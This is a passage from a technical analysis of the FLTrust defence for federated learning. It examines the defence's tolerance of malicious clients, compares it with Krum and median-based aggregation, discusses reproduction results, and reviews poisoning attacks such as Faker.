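Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with up to 95% of clients malicious and report that it tolerates up to 90% on MNIST with $q = 0.5$. Against the adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of FLTrust, their results on the six datasets support a lower limit of about 40% to 60%. For three of the six, the reported figure is too low or too vague to establish that FLTrust tolerates a majority of malicious clients.

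### From 0 to 95% on MNIST

The main test used 100 clients on MNIST with $q = 0.5$ and raised the number of malicious clients from 0 to 95. According to the paper, FLTrust's error stayed similar to the 0.04 error of FedAvg without an attack until 90 clients were malicious. The success rate of the Scaling backdoor attack stayed close to zero even with 95 malicious clients.

The scoring rule makes the result for the Krum and Trim attacks less surprising. Both attacks aim to push the global model backwards, so many of the malicious updates probably point away from the root update and score zero. Updates that score zero have no influence, so if all ninety malicious clients score zero, the server averages only the updates of the ten honest clients. Those clients hold about 6,000 of the 60,000 images, which seems to be enough for an easy task like MNIST.

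It is harder to explain why the backdoor failed. A client running the Scaling attack trains on its correctly labelled examples as well as on copies that carry the trigger, so its update should largely agree with the root update and earn a positive score. Rescaling removes the update's exaggerated length but not the backdoor. With 95 such clients against five honest ones, the attackers should hold most of the weight. The paper doesn't report the trust scores or the share of examples the attackers copied, so the reason is unclear.

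### Which figure holds for the adaptive attack

The paper gives two figures for the share of malicious clients that FLTrust can tolerate under the adaptive attack on MNIST with $q = 0.5$. The figure is up to 90% "under existing attacks and our adaptive attacks" in the comparison with other aggregation rules, but "over 40%" in the list of adaptive attack results for each dataset.

The 90% figure is best read as applying to the Krum and Trim attacks, and "over 40%" is the safer figure for the adaptive attack. The two don't strictly conflict, since 90% is over 40%. But the sentence that gives "over 40%" also gives "over 60%" for the IID version of MNIST, and it would be odd to describe a tolerance of 90% as "over 40%" there. The abstract also summarises the adaptive results as 40% to 60%.

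The discrepancy may come from the word "similar", which the paper never defines. Some errors in the comparison with other rules reach 0.90, which makes a rise of a few hundredths in FLTrust's error easy to overlook.

The mirror-image strategy, in which malicious clients cancel out the honest updates, is another reason to doubt the higher figure of 90%. It would raise the error to roughly 0.21 with only half the clients malicious. If FLTrust did withstand the adaptive attack with 90% of clients malicious, the attack must have failed to find this strategy.

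### The adaptive attack on six datasets

The table shows the share of malicious clients at which, according to the paper, FLTrust's error is still similar to FedAvg's without an attack. It also shows the errors at the default share of 20%.

| Dataset | Error of FedAvg, no attack | Error of FLTrust, adaptive attack, 20% malicious | Malicious share tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $q = 0.1$ (IID) | 0.04 | 0.04 | over 60% |
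| MNIST, $q = 0.5$ | 0.04 | 0.06 | over 40% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.14 | up to 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.16 | 0.20 | up to 60% |
| Smartphone sensor data | 0.03 | 0.05 | up to 40% |
| Tissue images (CH-MNIST) | 0.10 | 0.13 | over 40% |

The paper treats the gaps at 20%, which reach 0.04, as similar performance. This standard is generous for MNIST, where an increase of 0.04 would double the error.

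The clearest evidence that FLTrust can withstand a malicious majority comes from the IID version of MNIST, where its error was still 0.04 with 60% of clients malicious. FLTrust also tolerated 60% malicious clients on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For MNIST with $q = 0.5$ and for the tissue images, "over 40%" could mean slightly less or slightly more than half.

The sensor data has the lowest threshold, up to 12 malicious clients out of 30. It is also the only dataset with natural differences between clients. One dataset isn't enough to show that these differences are the cause, particularly as the model trained on it is also much simpler than the others. Still, the lower threshold is a reason not to assume that the 60% results would carry over to real users.

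### The conditions of these tests

The conditions in all these experiments favoured the defence. Every client took part in every round and took one training step each time, and the server drew its 100 root examples at random from the same data as the clients' examples. But the attacker was strong, because it knew every client's data and updates.

Cao and colleagues also varied the number of clients from 50 to 400 while keeping 20% of them malicious. With every number of clients, FLTrust's error under attack stayed close to FedAvg's error without an attack, including when 80 of 400 clients colluded. They don't report a similar test with a malicious majority.

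The experiments also don't combine a large malicious share with a biased root dataset. The bias tests used 20% malicious clients, as did Mouri and colleagues' results for the Purchase dataset. Even at 20%, some attacks ruined the model when 60% of the root dataset's examples came from one class. With more malicious clients, the method would probably tolerate less bias, so an operator can't assume that it will withstand 60% malicious clients and a bias probability of 0.4 at the same time.

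### How numbers overcome low scores

FLTrust gives a client with a low score little weight, but many such clients can together outweigh the honest ones. Suppose 90 malicious clients each score 0.05 and 10 honest clients each score 0.4. The malicious scores add up to 4.5 and the honest ones to 4, so the malicious clients hold 4.5/8.5, or 53%, of the weight.

The earlier formula for progress in the root direction then gives

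$$p = \frac{10 \times 0.4^2 + 90 \times 0.05^2}{10 \times 0.4 + 90 \times 0.05} = \frac{1.825}{8.5} \approx 0.21$$

With honest clients alone it would be 0.40. The table repeats the calculation for other malicious shares with the same scores.

| Malicious clients out of 100 | Their share of the weight | Progress in the root direction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 0.39 |
| 50 | 11% | 0.36 |
| 80 | 33% | 0.28 |
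| 90 | 53% | 0.21 |
| 95 | 70% | 0.15 |
| 99 | 93% | 0.08 |

The attackers' influence grows slowly at first and then quickly, because each extra malicious client also replaces an honest one. Increasing the number of malicious clients from 20 to 50 adds 8 percentage points to their combined weight, while increasing it from 80 to 90 adds 20 points.

If honest clients score $c$ and malicious ones score $s$, the malicious clients hold half the weight when they make up a share $c/(c+s)$ of all clients. That share is 89% for scores of 0.4 and 0.05, but only 67% if the malicious clients score 0.2. The share of malicious clients FLTrust can tolerate therefore depends on how much higher the honest clients score, which varies with the data and the attack.

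Malicious clients can hold half the weight without controlling the model, because it still moves towards the root direction and their updates do little harm if they cancel one another out. Colluding clients can prevent this cancellation by all sending the same update. When 90% of clients are malicious and each has a trust score of 0.05, their common update pushes the model perpendicular to the root direction by about 0.53 times the root update's length, more than twice as far as the model moves along that direction.

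### When the server samples clients

With millions of phones, the server would have to sample clients each round, which it never did in these experiments. Sampling makes a large malicious share more dangerous because the mix of clients varies from round to round.

If the server picks 10 clients out of 100 and 90 are malicious, the probability that it picks no honest client is

$$\binom{90}{10} \Big/ \binom{100}{10} \approx 0.33$$

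About a third of rounds, or roughly 660 of 2,000, would therefore contain only malicious clients. In these rounds, low scores don't reduce the attackers' influence, because no honest clients are present to outweigh them. If the attackers all send the same update and it scores 0.05, the model moves 0.05 root lengths forward and almost a full root length sideways.

Rounds with more honest clients than average don't make up for those with fewer. With the scores used above, the malicious clients' average weight rises from 53% when all clients take part to about 63% when the server samples ten. Average progress in the root direction falls from 0.21 to 0.18.

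Rounds with no honest client quickly become rarer as the number of malicious clients falls. They make up about one round in ten when 80 of the 100 clients are malicious, and about nine in 2,000 when 60 are. Rounds with a malicious majority are much more common. Even when only 40 clients are malicious, they outnumber the honest ones in about 15% of rounds.

When a server samples clients, the chance that a round has no honest client depends on the sample size as well as the overall malicious share. With 90 malicious clients, sampling 30 clients instead of 10 reduces the share of such rounds from 33% to about 2%.

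### Fine-tuning the last layer with ten clients

Perifanis and Pavlidis ran a more recent test for a tutorial at an October 2026 summer school. They started with a small image-recognition network already trained on ordinary photographs. They trained it further on 40,000 sketches in ten classes from Quick, Draw!, a public collection of drawings, until it classified 97.5% of test sketches correctly. They then froze everything except the last layer and trained that layer by federated learning for 50 rounds.

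Each of the ten clients held between 1,015 and 1,890 sketches, with a different mix of classes. In every round, each client went through its training data once in batches of 128, taking roughly 8 to 14 steps. The server did the same with a root dataset of 1,000 sketches, 100 from each class. The study therefore tests FLTrust with several local steps per round, unlike the original experiments.

The malicious clients altered their data but otherwise followed the protocol. In the label-flipping attack, they relabelled all their circles as donuts, and the success rate is the share of clean test circles that the model classifies as donuts. In the backdoor attack, they added a small white pattern to the corner of 20% of their sketches and labelled these as donuts. Here the success rate is the share of test sketches of other classes that the model classifies as donuts when the pattern is added.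 Without an attack, these rates were 0.6% for label flipping and about 0.4% to 0.5% for the backdoor.

The table gives the average trust scores over 50 rounds and the final success rates.

| Attack | Malicious clients out of 10 | Honest score | Malicious score | Malicious weight, FedAvg | Malicious weight, FLTrust | Success, FedAvg | Success, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 1 | 0.387 | 0.234 | 9.8% | 6.3% | 0.60% | 0.60% |
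| Label flipping | 3 | 0.413 | 0.227 | 34.3% | 19.0% | 12.60% | 0.80% |
| Label flipping | 5 | 0.429 | 0.285 | 50.1% | 39.8% | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| Label flipping | 10 | – | 0.230 | 100% | 100% | 97.80% | 97.80% |
| Backdoor | 1 | 0.385 | 0.187 | 9.8% | 5.1% | 0.73% | 0.62% |
| Backdoor | 3 | 0.419 | 0.219 | 34.3% | 18.2% | 21.87% | 1.76% |
| Backdoor | 5 | 0.429 | 0.159 | 50.1% | 26.6% | 31.27% | 4.02% |
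| Backdoor | 10 | – | 0.250 | 100% | 100% | 54.71% | 50.20% |

Honest clients scored between 0.38 and 0.43 on average and malicious ones between 0.16 and 0.29, so FLTrust reduced the malicious clients' weight without ever excluding them.

With half the clients malicious, FLTrust reduced the backdoor's success rate from 31.27% to 4.02%, and accuracy on clean sketches stayed within 0.2 percentage points of its level without an attack. However, the backdoor's success rate was still rising, from 3.00% in round 40 to 4.02% in round 50, so a longer training run might have produced a considerably higher rate.

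When every client was malicious, FLTrust made little difference. The backdoor succeeded 50.20% of the time under FLTrust and 54.71% under FedAvg, and label flipping succeeded 97.80% of the time under both rules. The malicious clients still received positive scores because most of their data was clean: 80% in the backdoor attack and at least 64% in the label-flipping attack. Their average scores were 0.23 and 0.25, well below the 0.38 to 0.39 that honest clients had when there was no attack. An operator with a record of normal scores might notice the drop, but this would not help the server find an honest update.

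The label-flipping results show that the share of malicious clients can be a poor measure of an attack's strength when clients' data differ. The attack failed with five malicious clients, even under FedAvg, while three raised its success rate to 12.60%. Perifanis and Pavlidis chose the malicious clients at random for each test. The three happened to hold 64.3% of all the circles used for training, and the five held only 21.4%. The attack's 0.60% success rate against FLTrust with five malicious clients is therefore not evidence for or against the defence, since there was no effective attack to stop.

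The study didn't test any share of malicious clients between 50% and 100%, the range that matters most for the claim about a malicious majority. Suppose nine in ten clients were malicious and kept the score of 0.159 they earned in the backdoor attack with half the clients malicious, while honest clients kept their 0.429. The malicious clients would then hold roughly 77% of the weight. Under FedAvg, a weight of 50.1% gave the backdoor a success rate of 31.27%. FLTrust also limits the length of updates, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the backdoor would probably work far more often than 4% of the time.

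The experiment favoured the defence in several ways. The attackers did not scale up their updates or adapt them to FLTrust, and the root dataset came from the same collection as the test images. Freezing most of the network also made the backdoor harder to plant, because the last layer can only use features that the network already detects. Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each configuration once, so small differences between the results may be due to chance.

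### Other tests

Tests of FLTrust with more than half the clients malicious appear to be rare. In their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues come close to half with a test on MNIST in which 5, 10 or 24 of the 50 clients are malicious. They averaged the results over IID and non-IID data and over two training methods, one with a single local step and one with several.

As the malicious share rose from 10% to 48%, FLTrust's accuracy under untargeted model poisoning fell by only about 1%. It did much worse against three backdoor attacks. Of the four defences in this test, FLTrust and a filter called DnC lost the most accuracy and had the largest increases in attack success. Cao and colleagues, by contrast, found a near-zero success rate for the Scaling attack with 95% of clients malicious. Their result therefore may not extend to other backdoors, even when the attackers are in the minority.

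*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* tests FLTrust with up to 40% malicious clients, but only as a way to detect them. In the setting where FLTrust did worst, its detection accuracy fell from 0.80 with no malicious clients to 0.62 with 40%, barely above the 0.60 it would have scored by labeling every client honest.

Clean server data can also be used in a different way, which may work better when a large majority of clients are malicious. *FedGuard* (2025) reports no loss of accuracy on strongly non-IID data with up to 90% of clients malicious, even when the type of attack varied within a training run. Its server uses a small clean dataset to simulate honest and malicious clients, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and removes the clients that the classifier identifies as malicious. If the classifier is right, the number of attackers matters much less, because removed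 clients add nothing to the total, whereas under FLTrust many small weights can add up to a majority.

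## Comparison with Krum and the coordinate-wise median

Krum and the coordinate-wise median are standard baselines in tests of FLTrust. Both rules use only the clients' updates, so an operator needs no clean data. However, they only work if most clients are honest, and they tend to do worse when honest clients hold different kinds of data.

### How Krum selects an update

In each round, Krum selects one client's update and discards all the others. Blanchard and colleagues introduced the rule and named it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire. The operator first sets $f$, the largest number of malicious clients it expects among the $n$ clients. For each update $g_i$, the server finds the $n-f-2$ other updates nearest to it, a set written $N_i$, and adds up the squared distances to them:

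$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2$$

The server then applies the update with the lowest score.

Krum ignores the distances to far-off updates because colluding clients could otherwise exploit them. If Krum minimized the total squared distance to all the updates, it would select the update closest to their average. One malicious client could then send a huge update that pulls the average far from the honest updates, and another could send exactly that average and be selected.

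Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum moves the model in a useful direction on average if $2f + 2 < n$, where $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious. This allows up to 48 malicious clients out of 100. The proof also assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution and limits how noisy they can be. With 100 clients and $f = 20$, it requires the typical noise in an honest update to be less than about 1/36 of the length of the true gradient.

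That condition is severe because, if each honest update is a shared part plus independent noise, it implies a cosine above 0.999 between honest updates. Perifanis and Pavlidis measured a cosine of about 0.4 between honest clients and the server, which corresponds to noise 1.2 times as long as the shared part. Krum may still work with that much noise, but the proof does not cover it.

### The median and the trimmed mean

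To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the clients' values for each parameter and takes the middle one. The resulting update usually combines values from many clients, so it may not match any one client's update. The operator does not have to estimate the number of malicious clients.

The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. It discards the $k$ highest and $k$ lowest values and averages the rest, where $k$ should be at least the number of malicious clients and must be less than $n/2$. With an odd number of clients, the largest possible $k$ leaves only the median.

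### Five clients, one or three of them malicious

Suppose the model has a single parameter, four honest clients send 1, 4, 7 and 8, and a malicious client sends −20. With $n = 5$ and $f = 1$, Krum scores each update by its distances to its two nearest neighbours.

| Update | Two nearest updates | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 and 7 | 9 + 36 = 45 |
| 4 | 1 and 7 | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| 7 | 8 and 4 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
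| 8 | 7 and 4 | 1 + 16 = 17 |
| −20 (malicious) | 1 and 4 | 441 + 576 = 1,017 |

Krum selects 7 and the median is 4, both reasonable given the honest clients' average of 5. The plain average of all five values is 0. Sending −2,000,000 instead of −20 would ruin the plain average but would not change either robust result.

A less conspicuous value does more harm to Krum. If the malicious client copies the lowest honest value and sends 1, the two clients that sent 1 each score 0 + 9 = 9. This is lower than the score of 10 for the client that sent 7, so Krum selects 1. The median is still 4.

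Suppose the attacker also takes over the clients that sent 1 and 8, and all three malicious clients send −20. The median of −20, −20, −20, 4 and 7 is −20. Krum cannot run with the correct setting of $f = 3$, because $n-f-2$, the number of neighbours used to score each update, is then zero. If the operator leaves $f$ at 1, each malicious update has two identical neighbours and a score of 0, so Krum also selects −20. The attacker could have obtained any other number in the same way. Without outside information, no rule can reliably identify the honest group.

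FLTrust has that information. If its root update is 3, the honest updates of 4 and 7 get a trust score of 1, the malicious updates get 0, and the result is 3. But with only one parameter, FLTrust returns the root update whenever any client has a positive score, because it rescales every positive update to 3. It can learn from its clients only when the model has more than one parameter.

When malicious clients are in the minority, the median lies within the range of the honest values, but attackers can push it to the edge of that range. With two clients sending −20 and three honest ones sending 4, 7 and 8, the median is 4, the lowest honest value. The harm depends on how far apart the honest values are.

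### When honest clients look like outliers

Honest clients' updates can differ so much that a robust rule discards what they have in common. Suppose three honest clients each hold examples of a different class and send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their average is (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), which helps with all three classes. The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the model does not change. Krum selects one of the three updates and ignores the other two classes for that round. With a root update of (1, 1, 1), FLTrust gives each client a score of 0.58 and produces the aggregate update (0.58, 0.58, 0.58).

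Attackers can also move the median further when honest clients disagree more. Suppose the honest values for one parameter follow a bell curve. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and all send very high values, the median rises above 62.5% of the honest values, to about 0.32 standard deviations above their mean. With 40 malicious clients, the shift is 0.97 standard deviations.

Attackers can do this for every parameter at once. If honest updates again consist of a shared part and noise, the total shift is 0.32 times the length of the noise when 20% of clients are malicious, so it is as long as the shared part when the noise is about three times that length. With 40% malicious, the shift reaches the length of the shared part when the noise is about as long as the shared part.

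This fits what Cao and colleagues found on MNIST with $q = 0.5$. Under the Krum attack, the median's error was 0.15 with 20% of clients malicious and above 0.85 with 40%. The trimmed mean's error also exceeded 0.85 at 40%. Krum's error reached 0.90 with only 10% of clients malicious.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of non-IID data on each rule in their benchmark. The table shows accuracy on MNIST, averaged over their model poisoning attacks and over training with one local step and with several.

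| Rule | IID data | Non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 73% | 52% |
| Krum | 71% | 46% |
| Median | 89% | 56% |
| FLTrust | 94% | 90% |

The median is close to FLTrust on IID data but far behind on non-IID data. Krum does slightly worse than plain averaging in both cases.

### The cost of comparing every pair

Krum compares every pair of updates, so it computes 4,950 distances with 100 clients and about 50 million with 10,000. FLTrust makes only 10,000 comparisons for 10,000 clients.

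The server also has to store all the updates before Krum can select one. For a network with 1.66 million parameters, 10,000 updates take up about 66 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The median is much faster to compute, but the server also needs every client's value to compute it. Both rules are practical if the server samples a few hundred clients per round, so accuracy is probably the more important difference between them.

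### The original comparison

Cao and colleagues compared FLTrust with FedAvg, Krum, the trimmed mean and the median on all six of their datasets, with 20% of clients malicious. These are the errors on two of them:

| Dataset and attack | FedAvg | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ($q = 0.5$), no attack | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| MNIST, Krum attack | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
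| MNIST, Trim attack | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| MNIST, adaptive attack | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, Krum attack | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, Trim attack | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive attack | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

Krum loses accuracy even when nobody attacks. On CIFAR-10 its error was 0.54, three times that of FLTrust, because each step uses one client's batch of 64 images and ignores the other 99 clients. On MNIST its error was 0.10 with both IID and non-IID data, so the lost accuracy there seems to come mainly from the noise in a single batch.

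Krum's error on MNIST stayed at 0.10 under the Trim and adaptive attacks but rose to 0.91 under the attack designed against it. Testing only the Trim attack would make Krum look like a good defence. An attacker who knows the aggregation rule will choose the attack that works best against it, so the highest error in each column is the most useful figure. On MNIST, it is 0.91 for Krum, 0.90 for the median, 0.23 for the trimmed mean and 0.06 for FLTrust.

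FedAvg did better than the robust rules under some attacks, such as the Krum attack on CIFAR-10. Cao and colleagues explain that these attacks were not optimised against FedAvg. FedAvg is still unsafe because it uses a plain average, which a single malicious client can control.

Krum's best results were against the Scaling attack. On all six datasets, the backdoor's success rate was at most 0.07 under Krum and 0.03 under FLTrust. Under the median, it was at most 0.05 on four datasets, but 0.13 on the smartphone sensor data and 0.96 on CIFAR-10.

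### Was the comparison fair?

Cao and colleagues gave Krum and the trimmed mean an advantage by setting their parameters, $f$ and $k$, to the exact number of malicious clients, which a real operator would not know. Setting either value too low can let malicious updates through, and setting $k$ too high makes the trimmed mean discard more honest values than necessary.

FLTrust had a larger advantage because only it had clean data, and that data came from the same source as the clients' data. On MNIST with $q = 0.5$, training on those 100 examples alone gave an error of 0.21, lower than the worst results of Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. At least part of FLTrust's advantage therefore comes from having the data rather than from its formula.

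A better test of the formula would compare FLTrust with other rules that use the same 100 examples. Several such rules existed, including *Zeno* and Fang and colleagues' filter, but Cao and colleagues did not test any of them. They also left out Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum that averages several of the lowest-scoring updates and so uses more of the honest clients' work. Every rule used the same learning rate. Krum's noisy updates might have done better with a smaller one, though training would have been slower.

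An operator with good clean data should still use that data, but the experiments do not show that FLTrust is the best way to use it.

### Attempts to repeat the results

*FoggyTrust* includes a re-run of the original comparison with code built on the official implementation. It used the same number of clients, share of malicious clients and learning rates as Cao and colleagues. These are its accuracies on MNIST:

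| Attack | FedAvg | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 89.7% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 95.2% |
| Label flipping | 93.8% | 90.1% | 89.2% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| Krum attack | 89.2% | 9.8% | 79.8% | 10.8% | 93.9% |
| Trim attack | 74.9% | 89.9% | 70.4% | 67.8% | 92.0% |

FLTrust was the most accurate of the five rules under every attack, as in the original paper. However, the median's accuracy under the Krum attack was 10.8%, about the same as random guessing, compared with 85% in the original. Because the results differed this much under nominally similar settings, neither figure is a reliable guide to how the median handles this attack.

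On CIFAR-10 the re-run did not reproduce FLTrust's own results.

| FLTrust's accuracy on CIFAR-10 | No attack | Krum attack | Trim attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 82% | 82% | 80% |
| *FoggyTrust* | 53% | 32% | 33% |

*FoggyTrust* calls the original accuracy abnormally high and suggests that it may have depended on an undisclosed starting checkpoint or preprocessing step. That could explain why accuracy without an attack was lower in the re-run. The attacks lowered FLTrust's accuracy by about 21 percentage points in the re-run and by at most 2 in the original, which is a more serious discrepancy. The re-run did not include Krum or the median on CIFAR-10, so it is unclear whether FLTrust would still have beaten them. I would not rely on the original CIFAR-10 figures until someone reproduces them.

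*FoggyTrust* also tested a harder task, with 30 clients and 151 categories of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras in the Karoo, Kruger and the Serengeti. Plain FedAvg was the most accurate rule both without an attack and under the label-flipping and Trim attacks. FLTrust's accuracy fell from 63.8% without an attack to 43.0% under the Trim attack.

The paper describes FedAvg's success under attack as counterintuitive and suggests that differences in weather, lighting and camera position may make trust scores unreliable. The size of the root dataset is another likely reason, since 100 photographs can hardly represent 151 categories. Training also lasted only 200 rounds, compared with at least 1,500 on the other datasets, so damage from the attacks had less time to accumulate. The result is still a warning that FLTrust can do worse than no defence when the root dataset matches the task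 poorly.

### Newer attacks and sampled clients

Mouri and colleagues ran a broader test, in which 20% of clients were malicious and most of the attacks were newer than FLTrust. They used Multi-Krum instead of Krum, and their data were IID except for the smartphone sensor data. The table shows the largest accuracy loss, in percentage points, from any of seven attacks. It omits an eighth, which they did not run against FLTrust.

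| Dataset | FedAvg | Median | Multi-Krum | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 84.9 | 13.7 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.5 | 38.2 | 22.4 | 9.4 |
| Smartphone sensor data | 90.2 | 12.2 | 10.5 | 10.1 |
| Purchase, all 100 clients in every round | 72.2 | 37.1 | 17.5 | 8.8 |
| Purchase, 100 of 10,000 clients per round | 72.2 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 6.7 |
| EMNIST, 500 of 50,000 clients per round | 70.0 | 15.3 | 22.4 | 6.9 |

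FLTrust lost the least in every row, although its lead over Multi-Krum on the sensor data is negligible. The last two rows are particularly useful because the server sampled its clients, which Cao and colleagues did not test. EMNIST is a larger version of MNIST that includes letters as well as digits.

Sampling seems to have hurt Multi-Krum badly on Purchase, where its largest loss rose from 17.5 to 45.2 points. This may be because the number of malicious clients sampled varies from round to round. If 20% of all clients are malicious, a sample of 100 contains more than 20 malicious clients in about 44% of rounds. If the clients shared the same 157,324 training examples, each would also have only about 16, which would make honest updates noisier.

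These figures probably make FLTrust look somewhat better than it is, since none of the seven attacks was designed against it. Without an attack, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also lower, at 80.2%, compared with 86.5% for FedAvg, 82.4% for the median and 81.6% for Multi-Krum. But its accuracy under the most damaging attack was about 71%, compared with 59% for Multi-Krum and 44% for the median.

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark also includes FLTrust, and on CIFAR-10 its lead depends on how clients train. These are the average accuracies under model poisoning, over IID and non-IID data:

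| Rule | One local step | Several local steps |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 55% | 66% |
| Median | 66% | 71% |
| DnC | 64% | 76% |
| FLTrust | 72% | 72% |

With several local steps, the median nearly matched FLTrust. DnC, which filters updates using the direction in which they vary most, beat FLTrust without any clean data. All the original experiments used one local step, so FLTrust's advantage may be smaller in systems where clients train longer between rounds. Averaging over attacks also makes a rule look better than its worst result does, and a well-informed attacker would aim for that worst result.

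Against data poisoning attacks on MNIST, including several backdoor attacks, FLTrust had the lowest average attack success rate of all the defences in the benchmark. Its rate was 18.8%, compared with 29.1% for Krum and 42.4% for the median.

### Choosing a rule

FLTrust is the best of these rules if the operator can collect clean examples that resemble the clients' data, particularly if the clients' data differ from one another or malicious clients might be in the majority. Mouri and colleagues also recommend it when a small trusted dataset is available, but they object that a root dataset violates the principle that the server should not store client data. The objection applies if the examples come from clients, but not if the operator's staff produce them.

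If the clients' data are similar and the root dataset may be biased, the median may be safer. On MNIST with IID data, the Krum attack raised the median's error to only 0.07. FLTrust's error was also 0.07 when images of the digit 1 made up 40% of the root dataset, but it was 0.89 when they made up 60%. With non-IID data, FLTrust still had the advantage at 60%. Its error was at most 0.13 under attacks that raised the median's error as high as 0.90.

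The median also suits an operator who has no clean data and no good estimate of the number of attackers, as long as attackers are a clear minority. I see little reason to use basic Krum, because it loses so much accuracy without an attack. Multi-Krum is a better option for a small federation that can put a low upper bound on the number of attackers. With ten hospitals, for example, the condition $2f + 2 < n$ allows at most three malicious ones. Mouri and colleagues recommend Multi-Krum when no root dataset is available and fewer than 20% of clients are malicious.

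Plain averaging is defensible when attackers are very rare and clients' data vary too much for a small root dataset to represent. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it good enough for real systems. Mouri and colleagues disagree, but the dispute is largely about how many clients an attacker can control. Shejwalkar and colleagues base their view on attackers controlling 1% of clients or fewer, while most of Mouri and colleagues' tests use 20%. An operator that chooses averaging should at least limit the length of each update, which takes almost no extra computation and stops a single client from dictating the result.

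## Attacks tested against FLTrust

FLTrust held up well against the adaptive attack that its designers built, but several later attacks did much more damage. In most of these, malicious clients send updates similar enough to the root update to receive a good trust score.

### The original adaptive attack

The attacker in this test has full knowledge, including the root update, and in each round it looks for the malicious updates that push the model furthest from its honest course. If $g$ is the combined update without an attack and $g'$ is the combined update with one, the attacker tries to maximise

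$$s^{T}(g - g')$$

where $s$ has an entry of +1 for every parameter that $g$ would raise and −1 for every parameter that it would lower. The attacker gains whenever a parameter moves less far in its honest direction, or moves backwards.

Cao and colleagues found that, with 20% of clients malicious, FLTrust's error under the adaptive attack was at most 0.04 higher than FedAvg's error without an attack on all six datasets. On every dataset, FLTrust's error was the same to two decimal places as under the Trim attack, which was not designed to target FLTrust. The search for adaptive updates starts from the Trim attack's updates, so it may have barely improved on them.

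The adaptive attack's search can find stronger updates when the root dataset is poor. On Fashion-MNIST, with 60% of the root examples from one class, the adaptive attack raised the error to 0.90, compared with 0.21 for the Trim attack.

There is no formula for the best malicious updates, so Cao and colleagues search for them by making random changes to an update and estimating from the results how to adjust it. They try 100 changes for each malicious client in each round, but the network for MNIST has about 140,000 parameters. The changes therefore capture only about 3% of the length of the gradient, which points in the direction that would improve the attack fastest. With the paper's settings, each change is also about 1.3 times as long as the update, which makes it a poor guide to small adjustments.

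One search found no malicious updates that do more harm, but this does not prove that none exist. The search's objective also counts only the damage in a single round, so it ignores harm that builds up slowly. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist and leave them to future work.

### How a harmful update can score well

The trust score reduces an update with many thousands of entries to one number. Suppose a malicious update consists of an honest part of length 1, whose cosine with the root update is $c$, and a harmful part of length $b$ at right angles to both the honest part and the root update. Its trust score is then

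$$TS = \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}$$

The table shows the effect when $c$ is 0.4.

| Length of harmful part, $b$ | Trust score | Harmful part after rescaling, in root lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.71 |

An attacker can make the harmful part of its update half as long as the honest part and lose only about a tenth of its trust score. If 20 of 100 clients do this with the same harmful part, they get 18% of the total weight and push the model in the harmful direction by about 0.08 times the length of the server's update in each round.

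That is a small push, but it adds up over hundreds of rounds if nothing reverses it. Honest training tends to reverse a change that raises the error on ordinary examples, but not one that affects only inputs with a backdoor trigger. A backdoor change of this kind also hardly alters the loss on the root dataset, so it is nearly perpendicular to the root update and barely affects the trust score.

### Faker

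*Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?* (Wang, Hu and Zou, 2023) presents Faker, an attack on defences based on similarity. It exploits the fact that two models can be equally similar to a reference even when their parameters differ greatly. The attacker knows which defence the server uses but cannot see the server's model or any other client's. It uses a model trained honestly on its own data as a rough substitute for the server's.

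Wang and colleagues tested FLTrust with 100 clients, each holding images from five of the ten classes. These are FLTrust's errors:

| Malicious clients | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| 5% | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The paper claims that Faker works with a single malicious client, but against FLTrust one malicious client in 100 raised the error by at most 0.03. When 20 malicious clients attacked in only one round, late in training, the error rose by 0.01 to 0.03. A small effect is expected because FLTrust limits how far each round can move the model.

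The large errors in the lower rows may overstate FLTrust's weakness. Wang and colleagues describe the rule as comparing each client's whole model with the server's, whereas FLTrust compares updates. All the models in a round start from the same parameters, so two whole models can be similar even when their updates are opposite. If the global model is (100, 100), the root update is (1, 1) and an attacker sends (−1, −1), FLTrust computes a cosine of −1 and gives the attacker no weight. The cosine of the whole models, (101, 101) and (99, 99), is 1.

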